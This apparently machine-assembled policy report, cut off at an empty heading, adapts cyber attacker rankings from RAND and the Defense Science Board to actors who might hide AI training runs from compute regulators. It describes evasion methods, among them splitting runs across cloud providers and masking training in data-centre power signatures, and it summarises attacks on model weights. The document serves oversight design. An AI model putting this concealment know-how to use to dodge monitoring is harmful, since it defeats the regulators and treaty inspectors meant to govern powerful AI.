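# Applying cyber attacker-capability tiers to the evasion of AI compute oversight

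## Compute oversight and why its evaders might be ranked

Compute oversight is the use of computing power to find and govern the development of powerful AI. "Compute" means both the chips and the processing they do. Oversight can include legal duties for training runs that reach a certain size, reports from the owners of large chip clusters, identity checks on customers who rent chips, export controls or, in proposals for international treaties, inspections. Any of these rules gives some people a reason to hide their work. A company may find the duties expensive, or a government that has signed a treaty may suspect that its rivals are cheating. These actors' budgets and ability to keep secrets differ by orders of magnitude, so the overseer (the regulator or treaty body that tries to catch them) has to decide which of them to prepare for.

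### What regulators count, and why

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training a large model takes so many FLOP that people write the total as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed then corresponds to the speed of the chips, in FLOP per second. Some rules limit total FLOP, and others limit FLOP per second. Policy papers usually measure speed in H100s. The H100 is a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second.

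In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari argues for regulating compute because outsiders can detect it, governments can withhold it and anyone can count it. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Few firms make the chips, so export controls and licences can restrict who gets them. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a legal duty can begin before a dangerous model exists. Training data and algorithms are much harder to oversee.

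Compute is only loosely linked to danger. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, algorithmic improvements have been adding the equivalent of a doubling in training compute about every nine months. The paper therefore treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A more sceptical newsletter essay from 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, pointed out that OpenAI's o1 models, which improve their answers by computing for longer after a question is asked, would probably have fallen outside a Californian bill written to catch the next generation of frontier models.

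Compute rules commonly use two kinds of threshold. A training threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply. A registration threshold is the size above which a chip cluster's owner must declare it. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both. It required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on clusters that had fast internal networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Overseers have much longer to find a cluster, which stays in place for years, than a training run, which ends within weeks or months.

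### The rules in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so the most demanding compute threshold now in force is the EU AI Act's. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, but the Commission's AI Office was still due to start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from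 August 2*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, when Morrison Foerster reviewed the field in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). States have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed it as current law in mid-November. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*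 (2026) compares with California's.

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, based on the chips' performance. Washington has revised the rules repeatedly since then, and they also cover chipmaking machines. According to Ansari, their weak point comes after the sale, because nothing in them verifies who ends up using a chip or detects its diversion through a third country. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

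Proposed treaties would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, which would have broken the treaty but is less than a third of the compute that triggers the European duties.

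The same draft would require registration of any cluster or network of chips faster than 16 H100s. Each country would have 120 days to move every such cluster into declared facilities and register it, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. The threshold is low in order to protect the training ban. By the drafters' arithmetic, 16 H100s working at half their peak rate would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to stay off the register is too slow to be of much use for a banned run. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sketches a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than 10^24. The choice of cap matters for any ranking of evaders, because far more actors can reach 10^24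 than 10^27.

### Training across many sites

Oversight of this kind is easiest when a training run happens in one large building, but runs can now be spread across several sites. In distributed training, chips at different sites train one model and exchange updates over a network. Large companies adopted it because enough electricity is hard to find in one place; *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Low-communication methods, in which the sites exchange data rarely, often cut that traffic by a factor of 500 and make it feasible to use ordinary internet connections. An overseer who looks for big buildings and big power bills may then find no single site that stands out, and each cloud provider may hold records of only a fraction of the run. Distributing a run tends to raise the total compute it needs, since training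 loses some efficiency as the number of sites grows. Runs over the public internet were also still small at the end of 2025. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) put the largest at between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the frontier, and a model of 72 billion parameters was in training. Those figures will have aged, since the scale of such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 and one more year at that pace would give roughly 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI nonetheless judged that such projects were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

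### What counts as evasion

Evasion means doing a training run that a rule covers while hiding it from the overseer. A developer who stops at 9×10^24 FLOP has not evaded the EU's threshold, even if they stopped there to avoid the duties and good engineering makes the model as capable as one above the threshold. The overseer may decide that the threshold is in the wrong place, but the developer has hidden nothing. A company that lobbies for a higher threshold or moves its laboratory to a country without one is also acting openly. Open defiance is not evasion either. Scher and colleagues note that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, which they leave to sanctions and other forms of pressure. Chip smuggling breaks an export control and may well equip an evader, but nobody evades a training threshold until they start the run.

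Some cases are harder to classify. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases, so a secret internal run can be evasion. Dividing a run among several cloud providers, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring, is evasion if the rule counts the whole run. The EU's rule does, because it adds up the compute that goes into a model, including synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning. If a rule counts only what one customer uses at one facility, the same conduct may be legal. Hyperdimensional raised this objection to the customer checks under discussion in 2024.

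A developer and a regulator could also honestly disagree about whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates count only the final pre-training run.

### What the public record holds

Writers on compute oversight discuss evasion of training thresholds mostly as a future possibility. Kryś and colleagues describe compute structuring in some detail, but they cite no instance of it and say they are uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, though they expect this could change as governments recognize the stakes.

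The absence of reported evasion is weak evidence that everyone complies. Successful evasion leaves no public trace, the figures are self-reported, and the EU has had the power to test them for only four months. Companies' lack of motive is a better reason to expect little evasion so far. The laws now in force mostly require documents, risk assessments and incident reports. A company that can pay for a 10^25 FLOP run can pay for those too, and it usually wants to sell the resulting model, which is hard to do in secret. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would give companies a stronger motive to evade, because complying would mean giving up the model. The present record is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave under a treaty.

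### Why rank the evaders

An overseer has reason to tell evaders apart because no single check stops all of them. Cloud providers' billing and usage records are available now, in Ansari's assessment, but they do not cover chips that an actor owns, and no provider's records cover its competitors. Software that separates AI training from other workloads has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to fool it. Electricity monitoring can reveal a large cluster but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Export controls may slow a foreign state but do nothing about a domestic company with a large stock of lawfully bought chips.

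Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an overseer's work under a treaty into three tasks: keeping declared chips from prohibited use, keeping new chips from slipping out of the declared system, and finding chips already hidden. They argue that the search for hidden chips fails first as the threshold falls, because a small facility looks like any other building and there are many more buildings to check. A lower threshold also means more actors are able to break the agreement, so enforcement costs more just as detection gets worse. Inspectors and intelligence services cannot look everywhere, so to use their time well, an overseer needs some idea of who could carry out a run of a given size and which checks that actor would face.

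The choice of technology depends on whom it has to stop. Scher and colleagues, relying on earlier estimates by Onni Aarne and others, expect that on-chip controls able to withstand a competent state acting covertly would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might be ready in months.

Ansari takes a step towards ranking evaders by separating commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states, to decide how much tampering governance hardware should withstand. Actors within each category differ greatly. A start-up and a company with several of the world's biggest data centres are both commercial actors, for example. Koopmanschap and Barten instead grade the problem by the size of the facility, which is weak evidence of who is behind it. No ranking of compute evaders by what they could train and conceal has become a standard reference. Cyber security does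 have standard rankings, notably the five operational capacity levels of the research institute RAND and the six tiers of the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. Planners use them to specify which attackers a given defence must withstand.

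## How RAND and the Defense Science Board rank cyber attackers

RAND created its ranking to help AI developers protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, defines five grades of attack and five matching levels of security. The Defense Science Board had addressed a similar problem a decade earlier, for American weapons and military networks.

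### RAND's five operational capacity levels

RAND defines each operational capacity (OC) level by a reference operation, which specifies the number of people, their skill, the time they spend, their budget, and the infrastructure and access they start with. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full and extends the scheme from model weights to research know-how.

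| Level and RAND's title | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the target organisation |
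| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information-security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target. Insiders have far fewer resources and less expertise but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in several professions, such as cyber security, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
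| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in several professions, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; the same kinds of state resources |

Each reference operation marks the top of its level, so an operation belongs to a level if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described. The reference operation's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so an operation just above the top of one level may have more in common with that level than with the top of its own.

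Each budget covers one operation by people who already have the listed infrastructure. An OC4 team has at most $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would pay for little beyond salaries. The government behind it must have used other money to buy its interception equipment and develop many of its tools. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the price of an attack, because states build capabilities once and use them many times. One more attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer to develop it from scratch.

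The ranking applies to operations, so the same attackers can appear at several levels. A capable hacker group is at OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable, and may reach OC3 when it commits its best people to one target for months. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It also cites an estimate that North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in its cyber forces. If that is a yearly figure, a single operation at the OC5 ceiling would cost as much as North Korea spends on cyber operations in 15 months to two and a half years, so a country can evidently be a serious cyber power without being able to mount one.

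The tier titles can mislead because they name institutions and criminals. RAND calls the titles intuitive examples and gives the definitions precedence over them. A criminal syndicate with 100 suitable specialists and a $10 million budget would resemble OC4 in size, but it would probably lack the legal cover and the ability to intercept communications that a state can provide.

RAND calls the levels "monotonic", meaning that each includes the capacities of all those below it. This helps with planning, because a system that can withstand OC4 should also withstand OC1 to OC3. To get this property, RAND had to combine funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure in a single scale, which it acknowledges simplifies how attackers differ. A rich but unskilled group, or a pair of brilliant hackers with no money, has no obvious place on the scale. RAND advises readers to choose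 the level that best fits the operation they fear and then adjust their defences where the fit is poor.

OC3 covers the most varied attackers of any level. It includes both a disgruntled researcher who has a valid login but no budget, and ten professional hackers with a $1 million budget and no existing access. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

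### From expert scores to security levels

The OC definitions describe an attacker's means but not which attacks a developer should expect, so RAND interviewed 32 experts to find out. Fourteen were staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior information-security posts. Six were information-security specialists in national-security agencies, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations and two insider-threat specialists.

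RAND drew on experts and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories and range from password guessing and software flaws to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. Some of the techniques are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

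The experts then helped RAND to score the feasibility of each vector at each OC level, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND set out several assumptions so that everyone would be estimating the same thing:

- The target is an average technology company with only the security measures that are available everywhere. If a vector exists to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the target has that defence.
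- An attack succeeds if it directly helps the thief to reach the weights, even if the thief needs other attacks to finish the job.
- The score covers the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to accept the cost and risk.
- Where a level contains different kinds of attacker, the score belongs to the one most capable of that attack.

Each score also refers to a single operation. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many operations are likely. If an attack had a 5% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Real attempts on the same company are not independent, since the company may fix a weakness after the first, but a low score still offers little reassurance to a developer that a state can attack repeatedly.

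RAND describes its published scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, and did not calculate them by averaging numbers. Some experts gave ranges or verbal comments, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. In later rounds, RAND showed them its tentative scores and encouraged them to concentrate on those they thought wrong. They could also argue about the results at in-person workshops. RAND disregarded opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack that its members had already carried out.

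RAND derives the security levels (SL1 to SL5) from these scores. It finds the lowest OC level at which a vector scores above 1 and places the corresponding protection in the security level of the same number. If a vector scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but 2 for OC4, the protection is first required at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are likely infeasible for the first three OC levels and feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a developer who worries only about criminals can leave them aside. The rule is cautious because a score of 2 out of 5 is enough to require protection.

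RAND adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation. A good system needs several layers because any defence may fail, and some measures work only in combination. The security levels therefore include a good deal of judgement that nobody could reconstruct from the scores alone. RAND also makes a weaker claim for the highest level than for the lowest. It says an SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the strongest states.

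The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied little on ordinary digital intrusion, such as stolen credentials or software flaws, but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways of reading data. They were especially divided on side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals that equipment leaks, and on access to large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor. Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about attacks specific to AI systems. They also agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

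The disagreement about states is partly due to a lack of public evidence. Most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An analyst who relied only on detected attacks would therefore underestimate the strongest attackers. Expert testimony reduces this bias, but outsiders cannot check it. The scores for OC4 and OC5 deserve less confidence than those for the lower levels, even though they concern the attacks that could do the most damage.

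### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The Defense Science Board ranked attackers as part of an 18-month study of whether American military systems would keep working under cyber attack. Its report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), sorts them into three classes of two tiers each, mainly by what they can do with vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone break into a system. The lowest class mostly exploits known flaws, the middle class can discover new ones, and the highest can create flaws in systems that were previously sound.

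| Class | Tier | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Use known flaws | I | People who rely on others for malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack |
| Use known flaws | II | More experienced people who can build their own tools from publicly known flaws |
| Find new flaws | III | People who discover and use unknown malicious code, often to steal personal and corporate data and sell it to criminals |
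| Find new flaws | IV | Organised, well-funded teams of professionals, criminal or state, who discover new flaws and develop ways to exploit them |
| Create flaws | V | States that tamper with commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery |
| Create flaws | VI | States that combine cyber operations with all their military and intelligence capabilities, and can do so at scale |

The Board drew the tiers as a pyramid because vast numbers of people can operate at the bottom and only a few states at the top. In 2013 it named the United States, China and Russia as examples of countries with Tier V and VI capabilities. It also gave each tier a nominal investment, the sum an attacker needs to operate at that tier. Ready-made attack toolkits then cost between $40 and $4,000 on web forums or the black market, while attackers in Tiers V and VI could invest billions of dollars and years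 of work. These sums are not comparable with RAND's budgets, because the Board estimated what it costs to become a certain kind of attacker, while RAND estimated what such an attacker can spend on one operation.

For example, the Board classed a malicious email from an unknown sender as a Tier I threat, and one from a sender pretending to be someone the victim knows as Tier II. It placed Flame, a highly complex and then recently discovered virus, in Tier IV because writing it most likely took a well-funded professional team.

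It added that the strongest attackers use the lowest-level methods that will achieve their aim, and hide among the many weaker attackers to avoid exposing their best techniques. A defender can therefore infer little about who sent a crude malicious email. Crude methods also often suffice. The Pentagon's red teams, which test its networks by attacking them, always got in with Tier I and II techniques, and could disrupt an exercise so badly that the organisers had to restart it without the cyber attack.

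The Board also remarked that states may work through proxies, giving a criminal group or company in the middle tiers capabilities it could never have developed itself. The Board thought this especially likely in countries that separate the state from commerce and society less strictly than the United States does. An attacker's tier can therefore change quickly when a government helps it, even if its own skills and income stay the same.

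According to the Board, Tiers V and VI differ largely in scale. Tier VI methods include spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access to equipment. Given enough time, these methods might penetrate almost any target, but each operation is slow and expensive. A Tier VI state has the money, people and equipment to run many of them at once, so a state that could manage only one every few years would not qualify.

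The Board used its tiers to decide what kind of response was worth attempting. It believed well-executed defence could handle Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the military would need to limit the consequences of successful attacks as well as protect against known flaws. The Board thought full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so the United States would have to rely partly on deterrence. RAND is less pessimistic about the most capable attackers and describes a system that might withstand an OC5 operation. But RAND was considering how to protect a model's weights, which a developer can lock in a small number of places, while the Board was concerned with nearly every digital device in the American armed forces.

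The Defense Science Board's later *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) groups attackers for the purpose of deterring them. It separates major powers such as Russia and China from regional powers such as Iran and North Korea, and both from a wide range of states and groups whose attacks each do little harm but together do a great deal. It warns that regional powers, and potentially non-state groups, might be able to carry out catastrophic attacks with tools they had bought or been given. The 2013 tiers are based on the assumption that few attackers can build advanced tools. Once such tools are for sale, an attacker's own skill is a less reliable guide to the damage it can do.

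### One operation under both rankings

A Soviet bugging operation shows where the two rankings differ. Between 1976 and 1984, the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad received sixteen modified IBM Selectric typewriters. Soviet technicians had replaced a metal bar in each machine with one that looked identical and transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. They could install the devices because the equipment passed through Soviet customs. The Americans learned of the operation, which they called GUNMAN, only after a friendly intelligence service tipped them off. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers worked six days a week and used X-rays to find the modification. They initially disagreed about whether the unfamiliar part was a Soviet device or a memory circuit that IBM had added.

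The Board presents GUNMAN as a Tier VI operation. The Soviets created a flaw in a sound product, which is enough for Tier V. They also combined the technical work with border control and traditional espionage, as the Tier VI definition requires. The method alone nearly settles the classification, although it also depends on whether the state could do such things at scale.

Ranking GUNMAN under RAND's scheme requires information about its staff, time and money. Control of customs is a state resource, so OC4 is the lowest plausible level. Two facts point to OC5. The operation lasted for years, and the bugs contained circuit technology that the agency's engineers had never seen, which suggests expertise ahead of the public state of the art. But bugging sixteen typewriters may not have required anywhere near 1,000 people, and taking one apart would not show an investigator how many had worked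 on it. GUNMAN could therefore be a very good OC4 operation or a modest OC5 one.

The Board's tiers are thus easier to apply after an attack, when investigators can usually see something of the method, while RAND's levels are easier to use in planning, when a defender has to decide how large an attacking team and budget to prepare for. The two rankings also differ on capable actors who use crude methods. If the Soviet Union had sent the embassy a crude malicious email, the Board would still have regarded it as a Tier VI actor using a Tier I method, but RAND would have placed the operation near the bottom of its scale. A disgruntled employee acting alone, whom RAND puts in OC3, fits none of the Board's definitions well, since they mostly concern the ability to write code, find flaws or draw on state resources.

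### Scoring skill, resources and stealth separately

Other schemes record attackers' traits without reducing them to one number. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), maintained by the standards body OASIS, is a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. A STIX entry for an attacker has separate fields for sophistication and resources, and OASIS suggests a vocabulary for each. RAND cites STIX 2.0, from 2017, for its descriptions of some of the traits that the OC levels combine.

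The seven terms for sophistication are none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. The descriptions of the top four closely follow the Board's wording for Tiers II to V, so a "strategic" attacker is a state that creates flaws by influencing commercial products. The six terms for resources are individual, club, contest, team, organization and government. A club consists of volunteers, and a contest is a short-lived group that breaks up once it achieves a single goal. An organization, such as a company or a crime syndicate, is larger and more durable.

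The two lists allow 42 combinations, including some that a single scale represents poorly. A gifted hacker working alone might be an "innovator" with the resources of an "individual". A government agency new to the field might have "intermediate" skill and a very large budget. STIX can also separate the attackers whom RAND combines in OC3. The insider may have minimal skill and an individual's resources, while the syndicate has expert skill and an organization's resources. Another STIX field records the type of attacker and includes a term for disgruntled insiders.

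The additional detail in STIX makes attackers harder to compare. STIX has no rule for deciding whether the lone innovator or the inexperienced government is the greater threat, and it does not assign security levels to the combinations. Its resource terms describe forms of organisation without giving headcounts or budgets, so two analysts could reasonably label the same group differently. The terms are also only loosely ordered by resources, since a contest among wealthy participants could easily have more money than a small team.

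Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, first published its generic threat matrix in 2007. The matrix ranks attackers on eight levels and gives each level separate scores for commitment and resources. Level 1 is the most dangerous, the reverse of RAND's numbering. The commitment scores cover how determined the attackers are, how well they can keep their activity secret, and how long they are prepared to work. The resource scores cover the number of technical staff, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical attack, and access to the target. A level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff, can work for years or decades, and scores high on everything else, while a level 8 attacker has a few people, works for days or weeks, and scores low on everything else.

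Sandia's matrix has a separate column for stealth, whereas RAND and the Board mention secrecy only in describing how attackers behave. The stealth score does not simply follow the size of the group. Levels 1 to 4 all score high, although level 4 has only tens of technical staff, and levels 5 to 7 score medium. Sandia treats level 7 attackers as a smaller threat than those at level 6, although they have more people and more time, and they know less about computers.

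The matrix is not an inclusive ranking either. Level 2 combines high knowledge of physical attack with only medium knowledge of computers, and level 3 has the reverse. A defender prepared for a level 2 attacker could therefore still lose to a supposedly weaker level 3 attacker.

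## What the cyber rankings assume, and what holds for compute

A planner who says that a system should withstand OC4 is using one number to summarize an attacking team's size, skill, budget, time and access. This works because of some general facts about hacking. RAND states a few of them, and others are implicit in how planners use the levels. The six discussed below matter most to an overseer who wants to borrow the method. None of them applies fully to hidden training runs, but most hold for some evaders or for some of the things evaders need.

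### Skill, money and access rise together

RAND can put several traits on one scale because the strongest intelligence agencies have plenty of all of them and most amateurs have little of any. This is partly true of compute. Chips, electricity and engineers all cost money, so a rich actor can usually train a larger model than a poor one. But the ability to conceal training is less closely tied to wealth. A big cloud company has enormous numbers of chips, but journalists, shareholders and regulators watch it closely. A security service may be very good at keeping secrets but own few AI chips. A start-up may be expert in distributed training but unable to pay for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

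An actor with money might eventually buy the rest, since a government can order chips and a company can hire people with experience of secret work. But both take time, and a large chip order may alert the overseer.

A single number also doesn't show which resource an actor lacks. Training requires chips, power and skilled people together, so the scarcest of them limits the run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about stolen research know-how, that a training recipe is little use to a thief without compute, data or engineers. An overseer could keep a single scale by scoring each evader on its scarcest resource, but the score would omit the most useful fact about that evader, which is the resource the overseer should try to cut off.

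*Generic Adversary Characteristics Summary Report* (Stewart, Davidson and colleagues, 1979), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of people who might attack or steal from a nuclear site, concluded that no type of group or individual was strong in every characteristic. The study drew on more than 650 books, articles, official papers and other documents. It also concluded that terrorists and organised criminals would commit the resources they thought a particular crime needed, which may be much less than they have. A company with 100,000 chips could likewise assign only a few thousand of them to a secret run.

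### The attacker wants something another party holds

A thief who wants a model's weights has to get past someone else's defences, but a company that hides a training run may already own the chips and the building and employ the engineers. This reverses the roles in RAND's framework, because the evader is protecting a secret (what the chips are doing) and the overseer is trying to discover it.

Some evaders resemble hackers more than others do. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes cloud tenants, who rent chips, from hardware operators, who own or run them. A tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or hardware, and must mislead a cloud provider that can monitor both. An operator controls all the software and decides when each job runs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that utilisation counters,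 on-chip clocks and records of memory traffic all come from chips in the operator's possession. An overseer could attach separate sensors, such as power meters, and secure them against tampering. The paper derives a cautious upper limit on how much hidden computing a given power record allows, but leaves open how tight such limits can be.

The tenant and the operator do face the same energy constraint, because training uses a certain amount of energy whoever controls the software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* therefore predicts that evasion methods will transfer reasonably well between them. An overseer who relied entirely on energy measurements might not need to distinguish the two, but one who also uses cloud providers' records does, because those records cover only the tenant.

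*Beyond Training* (2026), which concerns the oversight of models after training, builds on Ansari's work and classifies actors by role as well as resources. Its twelve categories combine three levels of resources with four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner (someone who trains an existing model further). A user and a developer with equal resources fall into different categories because they can interfere with different things.

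RAND includes insiders in OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count insiders as acting without authorisation if they pass information to someone who should not have it, even if their login was valid. This does not solve the problem, because an insider usually works against an employer whose other staff keep the logs and would like to catch the culprit. When the whole company is evading, those staff work for the evader. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation for the legal publication *Lawfare*, discuss a related difficulty as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests.

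Levels can be defined even when the regulated party may be lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to resist deception. These levels grade how much an outsider can rely on the audit, whereas a ranking of evaders would have to grade how well companies can deceive.

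Nuclear security specialists also found that burglary was the wrong comparison for some offenders. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1977) study considered the "white-collar adversary", who tries to divert nuclear material through deception and elaborate schemes instead of force. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Adversary modeling* used bank fraud and embezzlement to study threats from inside a facility, and hijackings and hostage-taking to study threats from outside. A dishonest data-centre operator is much better modelled as an embezzler who keeps the accounts than as a safe-breaker.

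### A capability can be used again cheaply

States can carry out many cyber operations because they can copy their tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the market price of a zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. They also cite an earlier RAND finding that an average of 6.9 years passes between when an exploit developer first detects such a flaw and when an outsider makes it public. A state that paid $2.5 million for a zero-day and used it in 100 operations would spend $25,000 per operation. Each use risks exposing the flaw, so a careful state may use the tool less often, but the same tool can work against many targets at once.

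A chip working on one training run cannot work on another at the same time. A cluster that needs 90 days for one run needs 180 days for two of the same size, and splitting a run into smaller ones does not reduce the total chip time. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer could theoretically hide the 5.8×10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. The developer would still need chip time for all 58 runs.

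Other parts of an evader's capability are easier to reuse. The cluster remains after the first run, and engineers keep what they have learned. The trained model is the most reusable part, because its owner can copy the weights and run them wherever there are suitable chips. An evader may therefore need to succeed only once, so the number of runs it could hide in a year would be a poor measure of the danger.

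Know-how also passes from one actor to another. When researchers publish a better training method, everyone with chips benefits. The method does not let anyone perform more FLOP, so it moves nobody up a ranking based on the size of run they could hide. But it may let some actors build the model they want without crossing the threshold.

### Success can be quick

Copying a file can take minutes or hours, and some research insights are short enough to explain in a half-hour call. A large training run lasts weeks or months, and the evader has to avoid discovery throughout. If an overseer has an independent 1% chance of noticing a run each day, a 90-day run has about a 40% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.99^90 ≈ 0.40). If the daily chance of detection is 5%, that falls to about 1%.

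*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how much an overseer gains by watching for longer. Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle of work, which produces a rhythm in the building's power use. The study looked for this rhythm in simulated data centres whose operators had declared that they were only running finished models. When the operator did nothing to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight hiding strategies tested, only one worked well. In its strongest form, it concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

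Hiding also increased the compute needed for training. The successful strategy did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each operation. In small-scale training, reaching the same loss, a standard measure of a model's errors, took between 93% and 267% more compute. If the increase were the same in large runs, training that took 90 days openly would take between 174 and 330 days in secret on the same chips, which would give the overseer more time to notice.

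These results also show why the simple calculation above can mislead. If the evader had an independent 73% chance of escaping detection in each of a day's 288 five-minute periods, the probability of surviving the whole day would be practically zero, yet up to 13% of the hidden runs did. The stricter false-alarm rate accounts for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that a run that evades the detector once tends to evade it again, so 90 days of observation give an overseer less than 90 independent chances to catch it. The overseer also gets these chances only at sites where it has a meter, which excludes undeclared sites.

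Cyber operations can also last a long time, and spies who remain in a network for years have to stay hidden for longer than most trainers would. But spies keep whatever they copied before they were found, and they may have copied what they wanted on the first day. An evader whose training run is interrupted has only a partly trained model, which may be almost worthless in the first weeks and nearly as good as the finished one in the last. Evaders therefore need concealment most in the early and middle parts of a run.

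### The act is hostile wherever it happens

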